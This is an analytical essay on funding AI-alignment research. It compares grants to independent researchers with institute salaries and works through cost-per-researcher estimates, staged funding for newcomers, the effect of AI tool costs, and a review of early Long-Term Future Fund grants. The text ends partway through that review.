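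A few funders can support a wide range of views if they back ideas they think are probably wrong. Wentworth and Hubinger compared how they would judge grant applications. They expected to rank them very differently but to agree on which deserved any money, because each would fund a project that made sense on the other's view. Wentworth said this worked because money was plentiful. In *April 2023*, Bergal (2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, when funding for such projects fell. Applications to the fund also rose, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Once a fund can't pay for every plausible project, its managers' rankings decide who gets to continue, and a researcher with an unpopular idea has reason to worry about the managers' opinions.

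Having several funders helps individual researchers. Steven Byrnes had a job and worked on alignment in his free time, writing about his ideas for about a year before he applied to the LTFF. The LTFF turned him down, but someone forwarded his application, and a different funder offered him a grant a few months later. With only one funder, he might have kept working on alignment in the evenings.

### John Wentworth

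Wentworth's career is an example of what supporters of funding individual researchers hope for. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried various things for a year, and received his first grant in late 2019. By spring 2021 he had published many articles online, and the LTFF gave him $35,000 to develop tools for testing what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Of the fund's six managers, four gave the grant the highest score, one scored it lower and one didn't score it. Hubinger was excited by the project but said he would have supported Wentworth anyway because of his earlier work. Two researchers at MIRI, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also thought highly of him.

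The hypothesis is that many human concepts, such as temperature or "tree", reflect patterns in the world that almost any capable mind would find useful. If it is true, an advanced AI will share some of these concepts, and researchers could look for them inside the AI and use them to specify its goals. Researchers may find nothing inside the AI that corresponds to what they want if the hypothesis is false.

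Wentworth explained how he had made part of this precise in *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a dialogue with Habryka, who was assessing a later application to the LTFF. Suppose two minds make the same predictions about some observations, X, which consist of several parts. Each mind explains the observations with hidden variables of its own, called latents. A latent Λ in the first mind is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

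- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts of X are independent, so that one part provides no further information about another.
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from X even when any one part is missing.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Distant regions of the gas are almost independent given the temperature, and a thermometer in any region can measure it. Suppose the second mind has a latent Λ′ that also makes the parts independent. Λ′ must then include all the information the parts share, which includes Λ because Λ is redundant, so anyone who knows Λ′ can work out Λ. If instead Λ′ can be worked out from any of several different parts, Λ includes Λ′. When both latents are natural, each therefore determines the other. Small departures from the conditions lead to small, bounded errors in this conclusion.

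*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this and shows that the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. Two people, or a person and an AI, could in principle translate between words for natural latents even if they think very differently, but they would still have to find out which words correspond. The theorem also doesn't show that a real AI has suitable latents. Habryka pointed out that a system could make all the right predictions from an enormous table of stored answers. Wentworth agreed, but he had separate reasons to expect that capable systems wouldn't work that way.

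Wentworth said in the dialogue that close to zero people had usefully built on his technical results, and that fewer than half a dozen had found technical problems in them. Habryka thought six careful critics was a decent number for new theory. Wentworth was considering simple products based on the work, because he expected to learn more from whether they worked than from other people's comments. He faced the isolation that Eth had worried about, even though he had far more readers than most independent researchers.

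The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) lists a further $50,000 for Wentworth's research, which a private funder paid on the fund's recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was still supporting him in 2025. He spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) calls them a major foothold and says one could argue that they are the only rigorous progress so far on the core problem. Much remains open, including how a mind should represent the information that natural latents pick out, what laws connect them, and how neural networks store them. One reader, who had tried to classify human concepts but had not followed the work closely since mid-2024, replied that natural latents did not look like much progress. The reader thought Wentworth had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory, and so had grouped together things as different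 as a particular tree and the idea of a tree.

Wentworth no longer works entirely alone. In January 2026 a former manager of MIRI's communications team began full-time alignment research with him. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations gave the newcomer about a week of material to study. Many of Wentworth's ideas had never been properly written down, so one of the newcomer's tasks for the year was to write them up. An institute might have made Wentworth do this sooner, or might have hired him to work on something else.

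Wentworth's success is weak evidence about the average independent researcher. People discuss his grants because he became well known, and few discuss the researchers who gave up after six months. Suppose a fund makes twenty equal grants, of which one produces ten units of useful research and the others half a unit each. The total is 19.5 units, or slightly less than one per grant. A donor who judged the fund by its best grantee would overestimate its return about tenfold. Wentworth was also an unusually safe choice in 2021, since most managers of the fund that backed him admired his record. It isn't yet clear how much his research has achieved, because that depends on whether the theory helps anyone align a real system.

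### What would have to be true

In the earlier illustration, the donor's $500,000 bought 37.5 productive months from independents and 25 from the institute, but that assumed every independent found something useful to do. If a third of them produce nothing, their total falls to 25, the same as the institute's. If half produce nothing, it falls to 18.75, and each remaining month must be worth a third more than a month at the institute for the independents to match it.

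Supporters can accept a much higher failure rate if the successes are valuable enough. They would need to show that independents produce important ideas more often per dollar than institutes do, and that the same people would not have had those ideas in a job. The results also have little value until other people understand and use them.

The donation also has to change what the researcher does. Researchers with the best records are the safest to fund, but other funders are also the most eager to support them. If a second donor had offered to cover Wentworth's $50,000 in December 2021, little would have changed. The donor's money would do more for someone with a promising agenda whom well-informed researchers rate highly but funders have turned down, as the LTFF turned down Byrnes.

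## The case for and against paying newcomers to explore neglected questions

Wentworth and Byrnes had both published ideas online before anyone paid them to do alignment research. Newcomers have usually published little, so donors need another reason to fund them. One possible reason is that a newcomer wants to study a question that almost nobody else is studying.

### Why a donor might pay for exploration

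Institutes mostly hire people to work on their existing research programs. For example, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities advertises for people who can build tests. An applicant with an unrelated idea about how models form goals will probably have to drop it or find funding elsewhere.

Neglected questions don't always need an independent researcher. AE Studio, a technology company, has an alignment team that looks for good ideas others have overlooked, whatever agenda they belong to, and lends engineers to theorists who need them. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in an online catalogue of alignment research, lists about 15 full-time staff on the team. AE Studio was still recruiting for this work in 2026.

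In a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, respondents generally did not think that current research agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). AE Studio ran the survey, and its own approach makes sense only if such gaps exist, but the finding is consistent with how much alignment researchers disagree about other questions.

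The first person to work on a question may also learn more than the hundredth. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on a question, the second researcher adds about 70 times as much as the 101st. But if the crowded question is 100 times as important as the neglected one, its 101st researcher still does more good. Early on, each new researcher may also add more than the one before, because a lone researcher has no shared software and nobody to check a result.

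According to EA Funds, many funders of early-stage work decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, which works only for ideas they already know about. The Transformative AI Fund instead takes applications from anyone, and its managers expect many of their best grants to go to projects they wouldn't have known to request. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy for this purpose, explains in *Grantmaking* that it can evaluate few applications. It therefore considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, which leaves newcomers without contacts little chance of funding.

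Open applications help only if someone can evaluate them. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme for projects on any subject, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. Some good ideas went unfunded because the evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. Ideas from outside any established agenda are probably the most likely to be turned down for this reason.

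A committee that looks for consensus can also pass over unusual ideas. To try to avoid this, the LTFF's managers leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain in the fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024. The managers thought strong enthusiasm predicted rare successes better than mild agreement did.

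Finally, a small grant gives the donor the option, but not the obligation, to spend more later. The LTFF paid $1,500 for computing for Joshua Clymer's first technical safety project. Clymer wanted to know whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones, where the people training them may be unable to check the answers. He and his co-authors found that models don't naturally do so, even when they probably have the knowledge they need. The fund's managers learned something about both the question and Clymer. But the grant didn't cover his living costs, which make up most of the cost of a longer trial.

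### A worked example of staged funding

Suppose a donor pays twenty newcomers $40,000 each for six months of work, or $800,000 in all. Each has a 10% chance of finding a promising direction. The donor then gives another $200,000 to each newcomer who finds one and stops funding the rest. The donor could instead fund an established agenda, where every $100,000 does one unit of good, so $800,000 does eight.

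On average, two newcomers succeed and receive $200,000 each in follow-on money, which brings the total to $1.2 million. That much money would do 12 units of good on the established agenda, so if the trials themselves produce nothing of value, each new direction has to do six units for the donor to break even. That is three times the good that $200,000 would have done on the established agenda.

The break-even multiple is 1 + *c*/(*pF*), where *c* is the cost of a trial, *p* is its chance of success and *F* is the follow-on grant. Here it is 1 + 40,000/(0.1 × 200,000), which is 3. If the new directions are four times as productive as the established agenda, the donor gets 16 units of good instead of 12.

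Being able to stop funding after six months saves the donor $3.6 million. Committing the full $240,000 to all twenty newcomers at the start would cost $4.8 million and produce the same two directions.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 |
| 20% chance of success | 2 |
| 5% chance of success | 5 |
| Trials cost $60,000 | 4 |
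| Follow-on grants of $1 million | 1.4 |
| Donor misses half the good directions and continues three bad ones | 8 |

The last row matters most. A donor who can't tell good directions from bad ones after six months misses some successes and also funds failures. The row for $1 million grants is more encouraging, because a larger follow-on grant spreads the cost of the search over more research. But that result depends on the new direction being able to use $1 million as productively as $200,000.

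Crowding on the established agenda strengthens the case for exploration. If the next dollar spent there does half as much good as the agenda's record suggests, a new direction that is 1.5 times as productive as that record is good enough to justify exploring it.

Nobody has measured how often newcomers succeed when paid to explore neglected questions, but the cost is easier to check. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 for six months' work on tools for alignment research. The fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* includes a lightly fictionalised borderline application for $60,000 over six months, although that applicant had already published research and so was not a complete newcomer.

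A donor with $500,000 could fund twelve trials at $40,000 each, but would have only $20,000 left to continue the successful ones. Funding eight would leave $180,000, almost enough for one follow-on grant, but there would be a 43% chance that none of the trials succeeds. Most donors of this size would have to rely on a larger funder for the second stage. The cost of follow-on grants should still be counted, because the larger funder could spend that money on other things.

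### Choosing the wrong question

Wentworth thinks the most common mistake newcomers make is having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are or how their work would help overcome them. Such a person may choose a question because it is easy to start on. A donor can screen for this by asking applicants which problems in the field they consider most important and how their project would help solve one. But a donor who doesn't know the field may mistake a confident answer for a good one.

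Experienced researchers may also have neglected a question because they looked at it and saw nothing promising. They rarely write up failed attempts, so a newcomer can repeat one without knowing. But a question may instead be neglected because companies have no use for the results, progress is hard to measure, or the work needs mathematics that few alignment researchers know. An applicant who can explain why others have left a question alone, and why that reason doesn't count against it, is a much stronger candidate than one who has only noticed that nobody works on it.

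Researchers disagree about how much the field should reward attempts that fail. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) argued that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious research, and thanked people whose ambitious projects had led nowhere. The thanks extended to projects that others could see were hopeless at the time, unless they were likely to do active harm. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that it was hard to agree without knowing which projects Braun meant. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people who took it up could have done something more useful.

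If Shlegeris is right, the worked example leaves out a large potential loss. A failed trial wastes $40,000, but a direction that looks promising at first can occupy hundreds of people for years before it disappoints. Some of what those people learn may still be useful. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its interpretability team gave up an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models and turned to more practical problems. The team found that its skills transferred well to important, neglected problems outside its old field.

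### Working without correction

Isolation is harder on newcomers than on experienced independent researchers, who can compare a failing project with earlier ones. One compromise is mentored exploration, in which the newcomer chooses the question and someone experienced regularly checks the work.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gave each shortlisted applicant four weeks to improve their proposal with a research sponsor from the institute. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute told applicants to expect monthly calls with the sponsor once a project was under way. It had no preference for teams over single researchers, and it planned to pair most independent researchers with an organisation that would receive and manage the grant.

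Supervising each of the twenty newcomers in the example for an hour a month would take 120 hours over six months, or only about three weeks of a senior researcher's time. An hour a week would take about three months, which is a lot to ask of someone who could be doing research. A monthly call may be enough to stop a hopeless project, but newcomers probably won't learn how to do research from it.

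Fellowship programmes offer closer supervision. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that accept people from outside the usual academic and company routes, and most of them don't require a PhD. But fellows often work on a mentor's project. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* studied the projects on offer at four programmes to see which research senior researchers were backing. Fellows who join those projects get the correction they need, but they mostly add to research a mentor has already chosen. A donor who wants newcomers to explore neglected questions under supervision would have to pay mentors to supervise the newcomers' own ideas.

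### Speeding up AI capabilities

Alignment research can speed up AI development, as it did with WebGPT. The LTFF faced this problem when it gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their research on activation addition into an academic paper. Activation addition changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it as it runs. The fund's managers thought the research was good, but worried that easier steering would make models more commercially attractive. Linchuan Zhang, the fund report's main author, guessed that they had made the right decision. He added that he and other managers often found such cases difficult and couldn't give donors strong assurances that the fund would never pay for harmful work.

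Newcomers are less likely than a large institute to speed up AI much, since they have fewer readers and less computing power. But staged funding depends on rare successes, and a successful method can spread quickly no matter who invented it. A donor can reduce this risk by agreeing with the newcomer, before the project starts, on whom to consult before publishing.

AE Studio treats the overlap as an advantage. Its researchers prefer methods that make a model both safer and more capable, a combination they call a "negative alignment tax". AI companies would have a commercial reason to adopt such a method. A donor who thinks AI is advancing too fast would see that appeal as a drawback.

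### Who bears the risk

The donor in the example can spread the risk over twenty people, but a newcomer can't spread the risk to their own career. On average, eighteen of them finish their six months with no promising direction and no further grant, and some will have left jobs to try. Independent work can also be bad for people's health. When the LTFF's managers gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, one point in the grant's favour was that universities offer more social support and better mental health safeguards than independent research.

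Some newcomers can limit the risk by starting in their spare time, as Byrnes did, although that is hard for people with demanding jobs or young children. Donors can also support people whose trials fail while they look for other work. Giving $10,000 to each of the eighteen whose trials failed would add $180,000 and raise the break-even multiple from 3 to about 3.5. That seems a reasonable price for making the trial less frightening, and it might attract people who would otherwise stay in their jobs. Applicants should also know the odds before they resign, because a 10% chance of success may be acceptable to a funder with twenty grantees but too low for any one of them.

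### When a question stops being neglected

Funders who look for neglected questions have to move on once those questions are no longer neglected. In the report on the LTFF's grants up to March 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues announced a higher bar for mechanistic interpretability projects because more funding and jobs were now available elsewhere. They attributed the new funding and jobs largely to recent advances in the area, some of them by the fund's own grantees, and hoped the higher bar would encourage work on other agendas. They called the change mild or moderate and were still broadly optimistic about interpretability.

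This policy makes sense for a fund that wants to support work that would otherwise go unfunded, but a researcher who helps make a question popular may then find it harder to get a second grant from the funder that took the first risk. That does little harm if other funders are actually supporting the work by then.

Large funders don't always stay in an area. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment. The donor gave partly because large funders had been moving away from interpretability and from agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. The donor conceded that the gift mattered less than it would have to a smaller project, because PIBBSS already had a large budget. This donor saw interpretability as more in need of money, whereas the LTFF's managers saw it as less in need of theirs.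 Both may have been right when they wrote, since an area's funding can change quickly.

### Recent calls for newcomers and neglected ideas

Several large funders have recently invited newcomers to apply, but on different terms. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* encouraged applications even from people who had "barely thought about" its topics, and asked for only 300 words at first. But the funder chose those topics itself. Its *TAIS RFP* lists 21 research areas and sets a higher bar for a few of them, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Newcomers with ambitious ideas of their own could apply but faced a harder test than those working on topics the funder preferred. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150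 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, but that total doesn't show how much went to newcomers.

The Alignment Project was open to a wider range of subjects. The UK AI Security Institute invited people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, as well as researchers from fields that might never have considered it. The project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winning projects include work in economics, learning theory and cognitive science. Some of the winners it highlighted are new to alignment but are experienced researchers. Bergemann and Morris, for example, hold named professorships at Yale and MIT. Funders can judge such people by their earlier work, and a professor whose project fails still has a job. A funder can therefore bring new ideas into alignment without funding unknown people, which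 weakens the case for paying someone with no record in any field.

Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, explicitly aimed its 2026 call at neglected work. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* program typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000 for work on subjects such as AI insurance and community-owned computing hardware. Individuals can apply, but the institute strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. Working at a hub gives grantees some of the company that independent researchers lack. The institute also gives priority to teams with proven expertise, so the program is not mainly for beginners. Applications closed on 31 October and the review takes about three months, so there are no results yet.

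Thinking Machines Lab suggests directions for the safety research that its computing credits support, but deliberately leaves the list open. One suggestion is to find out whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems more than its ability to attack them. A newcomer could test a small version of that question without a large budget if someone else covered their living expenses.

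The new funds for individuals have barely started. The Transformative AI Fund could spend its initial $1 million on 25 trials like those in the example, but would then have nothing left to fund the successes. Lightcone Commons has more money, with $15 million to $25 million expected for its first round and further rounds about every three months, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*. Individuals can apply, and the organisers have already imported most of the LTFF's applications. Each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much weight to give them, so an unusual project can win money even if only one trusted evaluator ranks it highly.

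## What a year of research costs in each setting

The earlier illustration put a year of independent work at $80,000 and a year at an institute at $200,000. Published grants and tax filings allow better estimates. A donor needs to know the fully loaded cost of a researcher-year, which covers everything one person's full-time research takes: pay, taxes, management, an office, computing and the work of choosing whom to fund.

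### The independent researcher's budget

The LTFF's stipends varied so much that any single figure is partly arbitrary. Among the grants that Zhang and colleagues list for 2023 and 2024, Nicky Pochinkov received $71,695 for a year, Thomas Kwa $75,000 for six months, and Wentworth $200,000 for a year. Several people, including Logan Smith, received $40,000 for six months, so $80,000 a year is a reasonable middle figure.

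Computing used to add little to the cost. Scott Viteri received $10,000 for a year of computing, and Felix Binder received $2,000 for one experiment. A fiscal sponsor, if the researcher needs one, usually keeps a percentage of the grant. The funder's own work also costs money, which is easy to overlook because the Long-Term Future Fund raised money for its running costs separately and passed on every dollar that donors gave for grants. Lightcone Commons openly charges 3% for its platform and 2% for its evaluators.

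| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $80,000 | Two LTFF stipends of $40,000 |
| Computing | $10,000 | Viteri's grant |
| Fiscal sponsor | $7,200 | An assumed fee of 8% |
| Funder's work | $4,860 | 5%, as at Lightcone Commons |
| **Total** | **$102,060** | |

The LTFF's caseload suggests that 5% is about right for small grants. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 3.3 applications for each one it accepted. If reading an application takes three hours and setting up a grant takes ten, each grant requires about 20 hours of work. At $100 an hour, that is $2,000, or nearly 6% of the average grant of $34,600. At the same rate, spending 100 hours examining an institute before giving it $500,000 would cost only 2% of the grant.

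A published grant can be smaller than the full cost of a researcher. In 2023 the LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach to alignment, $100,000 for two years. This covered half of her funding, at $50,000 a year, and MIRI was paying the other half, according to Bergal's report. The fund also gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, $30,000 for operational support to a research group called Team Shard. The group's stipends don't include that money.

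### The institute's budget

MIRI spent $6,508,701 in 2024, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Pay and benefits came to $4,895,175, grants to others to $280,536, and everything else to $1,332,990. MIRI employed 28 people during the year, so the average is:

$6,508,701 ÷ 28 = $232,454 per person

Many of those 28 people were not researchers, since MIRI also has communications and administrative staff. If five were administrators, dividing the total among the other 23 gives $283,000 each. The 28 also include anyone who left partway through the year, so a full year of someone's work costs more than the average. Leaving out MIRI's grants to others lowers the average across all 28 slightly, to $222,000. MIRI's accounts are a fair guide to the cost of employing someone at a small American nonprofit, but not to the cost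 of an alignment result, because its research in 2024 was about AI governance, including ways to verify international agreements.

METR, which tests models, appears to cost more per person. *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page of tax data published by the news organisation ProPublica, shows that METR spent $8,234,524 in 2024, including $4,080,637 on salaries. The page doesn't give the number of staff, but METR spent about $2.02 in total for each dollar of salary. If the average salary was $200,000, METR had about 20 people at $404,000 each, and if it was $150,000, about 27 people at $303,000 each. Six technical staff named in the filing earned between $145,000 and $268,000, including pay from related organisations. The average was probably lower, because charities have to name their best-paid employees.

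Half of METR's spending went on salaries, and the rest included payroll taxes, benefits, offices and computing. MIRI spent only $1.33 for each dollar of pay, partly because its pay figure already includes benefits. A group of theorists would probably have costs closer to MIRI's, and a group that trains or tests large models closer to METR's.

Donors who dislike overhead often look at the share of spending that goes to management and fundraising. It was about 23% at MIRI and 12% at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, according to tax data republished by Siviq. This share is a poor measure of efficiency because an institute can count a research manager's salary as research, while its total spending per researcher is harder to disguise.

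If we use MIRI's average as the institute's cost, the donor's $500,000 buys 4.9 years of independent work or 2.2 years at an institute. The earlier round numbers gave 6.25 and 2.5 years, so the independent's advantage is slightly smaller than first estimated.

### The cost of useful work

A cheap year of research is a bad purchase if nothing comes of it. The cost of a unit of useful work is

*C* ÷ (*p* × *v* × *s*)

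where *C* is the fully loaded cost, *p* is the chance of useful output, *v* is the value of that output, and *s* is the share of it that would not have happened without the grant. Suppose an independent has a 40% chance of producing something useful in a year and someone at an institute has a 70% chance. In both cases the output is worth one unit, and 70% of it depends on the grant. The independent's useful work then costs $102,060 ÷ (0.4 × 1 × 0.7), or about $365,000 per unit, and the institute's costs about $474,000.

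The break-even point follows from the same formula. Write *u* for *p* × *v* × *s*, the useful work that a year's funding adds, and use 1 for the independent and 2 for the institute. The independent is the better purchase when

*C*₁ ÷ *u*₁ < *C*₂ ÷ *u*₂

Rearranging gives *u*₁ ÷ *u*₂ > *C*₁ ÷ *C*₂. The right-hand side, *r*, is the independent's cost as a fraction of the institute's, which here is 102,060 ÷ 232,454, or 0.44. The independent is the better purchase if they add more than *r* times as much useful work as an institute's researcher, so half as much is enough but 40% is not.

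Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the result is:

| Assumption | Independent, cost per unit | Institute, cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $365,000 | $474,000 |
| Independent has a 30% chance of useful output | $486,000 | $474,000 |
| Institute's output is worth 1.5 times as much | $365,000 | $316,000 |
| Only 35% of the independent's output depends on the grant | $729,000 | $474,000 |
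| Only 35% of the institute's output depends on the grant | $365,000 | $949,000 |
| Institute costs $404,000 per person | $365,000 | $824,000 |
| Independent's stipend is $200,000 | $851,000 | $474,000 |

The last row uses Wentworth's stipend, which puts *r* slightly above 1. He would therefore have to do at least as much good as the institute's researcher, and the LTFF's managers presumably thought he would.

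The cost of a year of research differs by less than a factor of two even between MIRI and METR, while the value of two researchers' work could easily differ tenfold. The chances and shares in the table are invented, and better estimates would have to come from the results of past grants. A stipend for a newcomer may also add a researcher to the field, a benefit not included in the formula.

### What researchers pay themselves

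An independent researcher often pays part of the cost by accepting less money. Caleb Parikh, then the director of EA Funds, wrote in an appendix to Bergal's report that the LTFF commonly offered about 70% of what a grantee would earn in industry. At that rate, a grantee receiving $80,000 could have earned about $114,000 in industry. The fund also provided no health insurance, office or operations support. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration, so matching the industry job would take $137,000 to $160,000. The researcher in effect contributes the difference, $57,000 to $80,000 a year.

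Adding this to the donor's $102,000 brings the full cost to between $159,000 and $182,000, and *r* to between 0.68 and 0.78. These figures overcorrect, because people at institutes also turn down better-paid jobs. Parikh said some of the fund's grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, well above what METR paid its technical staff. But he thought the fund's grants were probably smaller than salaries at established safety organisations, so independent researchers probably give up more than institute staff.

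A donor who wants the most research for their own money might be happy to let researchers bear this cost, but some researchers will refuse. Parikh expected lower stipends to push some grantees into industry. Habryka's reason not to pay much more was that generous grants with little supervision attract people who hope to get away with doing very little. When money became scarce, he considered cutting stipends and accepting the loss of talent, but he hadn't decided by the time of the 2023 report.

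Independents also bear more risk. In 2023 the LTFF paused about 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund, because it didn't know how much money it would have. An institute with a year's reserves can keep paying its staff while a funder decides, but an independent whose renewal is late has to live on savings or find other work.

### Legal and administrative friction

The Long-Term Future Fund's last chair wrote that its parent charity could comfortably make most of the fund's grants. The grants that involved disproportionate time and legal risk went to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy, and they included many that the chair found most exciting.

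Some of the legal work appears in the fund's April 2023 report, which includes three appendices that its lawyers asked for. One explains how the managers set stipends, another lists who is eligible, and the last explains how paying people to learn about AI alignment serves the fund's charitable purposes. Donors to an institute that is already a charity don't have to provide most of these explanations.

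The 5% in the independent's budget may cover the hours spent on administration but not the loss of grants that friction prevents. If a fund turns down its best applicant for legal reasons and supports its tenth-best instead, its administrative costs may fall while the research it pays for gets worse. Over time, the chair began to avoid considering projects that the parent charity would find hard to handle. The chair thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for the charity but did not want to keep making it. EA Funds is working on smoother procedures for the Transformative AI Fund, which can still make grants for such projects.

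A donor can avoid some of the administrative work by paying through a fiscal sponsor, though someone still has to decide whether the project is worth funding. The LTFF paid Thiergart and MacDiarmid through FAR.AI, and others through Ashgro, a charity that acts as a sponsor.

### What the institute's next dollar buys

Dividing an institute's spending by its staff gives the average cost of a researcher-year, but the donor's $500,000 may not buy any extra researcher-years at that price. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, so another $500,000 would at first have gone into its reserves. Reserves can help an institute hire with confidence, but they don't produce research until the institute spends them.

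MIRI, by contrast, took in $1.5 million, spent $6.5 million, and ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets, enough for more than two years at that rate of spending. A gift would have let it continue longer but might not have added any research that year.

Redwood Research shows how quickly an average can go out of date. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists 2024 spending of $2.92 million and revenue of $22,100. Coefficient Giving recently committed more than $70 million to Redwood over two years, which is at least $35 million a year, or about 12 times its 2024 spending. To use this money as productively as it used the first $2.92 million, Redwood would have to find many more good researchers or expensive experiments worth running. A small donor's gift would be in addition to Coefficient Giving's money.

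The gift may also replace another funder's money, in which case *s* is close to zero. When the recipient is an individual, a small funder can sometimes adjust the grant to avoid this. While the LTFF was considering a year's stipend for a biosecurity researcher, another funder offered to cover most of it, so the LTFF paid only the remaining $17,000.

New institutes are an exception to much of this, because they have no reserves and few other funders. In 2023 the LTFF gave Jessica Rumbelow $195,000 for the first year of an organisation studying the inner workings of AI models, which is less than MIRI's average cost for one employee. The LTFF also gave Palisade Research $98,000 for its first six months, including a stipend for its founder. Such grants cover a founder's time and some operating costs for close to what an independent researcher costs, though most new organisations will become more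 expensive if they succeed.

### Cheaper places

Location can affect the cost more than the choice between an institute and a stipend. The LTFF's rule was to pay 70% of the industry salary in the place where the grantee would work, so people in cheaper cities received smaller grants. Iván Godoy received $6,000 to study and do research full-time for six months and to start a local group in Buenos Aires. A donor could fund nearly seven grants of that size for the price of one $40,000 grant.

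Institutes can save in the same way. Palisade's tax data show 18 people in Europe and $336,070 of spending there, or about $18,700 each. That is too little for a full-time salary in most of Europe, so many of them probably worked part-time or for part of the year. Still, the data suggest that an institute needn't hire everyone in San Francisco. If moving somewhere cheaper cuts both costs by 30%, *r* stays the same and the donor gets more research whichever they fund. An independent can usually move more easily than an institute, but if they move away from every other alignment researcher, they may lose useful conversations worth more than the rent they save.

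### The price of AI tools

These accounts mostly date from 2023 and 2024, when a researcher's AI tools cost little. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than twice what METR paid any of the six technical staff. Smith's $40,000 stipend would cover less than 17 days of that use. The donor's $500,000 would cover about ten months of it for one researcher, with nothing left to pay the researcher.

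Few people outside the leading companies will spend this much. OpenAI doesn't have to pay list prices for its own models, and more than two thirds of its researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents working at once. The amount of use is also a poor measure of how much of the output was good. But use is growing fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the recent growth at list prices, and ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* describes daily use by the heaviest users.

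Even moderate use changes the comparison. The table adds the same AI spending to both researchers' costs, leaving aside any extra fees:

| AI use per working day | Independent, per year | Institute, per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $102,000 | $232,000 | 0.44 |
| $100 | $127,000 | $257,000 | 0.49 |
| $400 | $202,000 | $332,000 | 0.61 |
| $2,400 | $702,000 | $832,000 | 0.84 |

As AI takes up more of the budget, an independent researcher's lower pay and overhead save a smaller share of it. At OpenAI's median, an independent would have to be 84% as productive as an institute researcher to be worth funding, instead of 44%.

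Credit grants can close some of the gap for moderate users. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits, which equals $200 a day for a year, or 21 days at OpenAI's rate. The credits pay for training models with downloadable weights and don't cover another company's coding agents, so they might be enough for a researcher whose main expense is training models. The $12,000 computing budget for a MATS fellow would last five days at OpenAI's rate or nearly six months at $100 a day.

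Falling prices will help some researchers more than credits do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on major tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, AI use that costs $2,400 today will cost $240 to $480 in a year. ITPro reports that one index of AI prices fell by about half between June and early September 2026. A researcher who can wait a year to run an expensive experiment could therefore save most of its cost. Someone who always needs the newest model may save nothing, since the paper also observes that much recent progress has come from models that cost more to run.

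AI agents might also make independent researchers more productive. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, but if agents can do much of an engineer's work, they should help most where a researcher has no engineer. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". Someone working alone would have more results to check, and no colleagues to help check them or choose the questions.

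## What the money has produced

Few people have checked what past alignment grants achieved, so the cost comparison between independent researchers and institutes had to use invented success rates.

### The LTFF's early grants

The main attempt for the LTFF is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Nuño Sempere reviewed grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. For each one, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum (the last two are websites where many alignment researchers publish) and judged whether the project had gone as well as expected. The aim was to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. Sempere set aside five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 into five classes:

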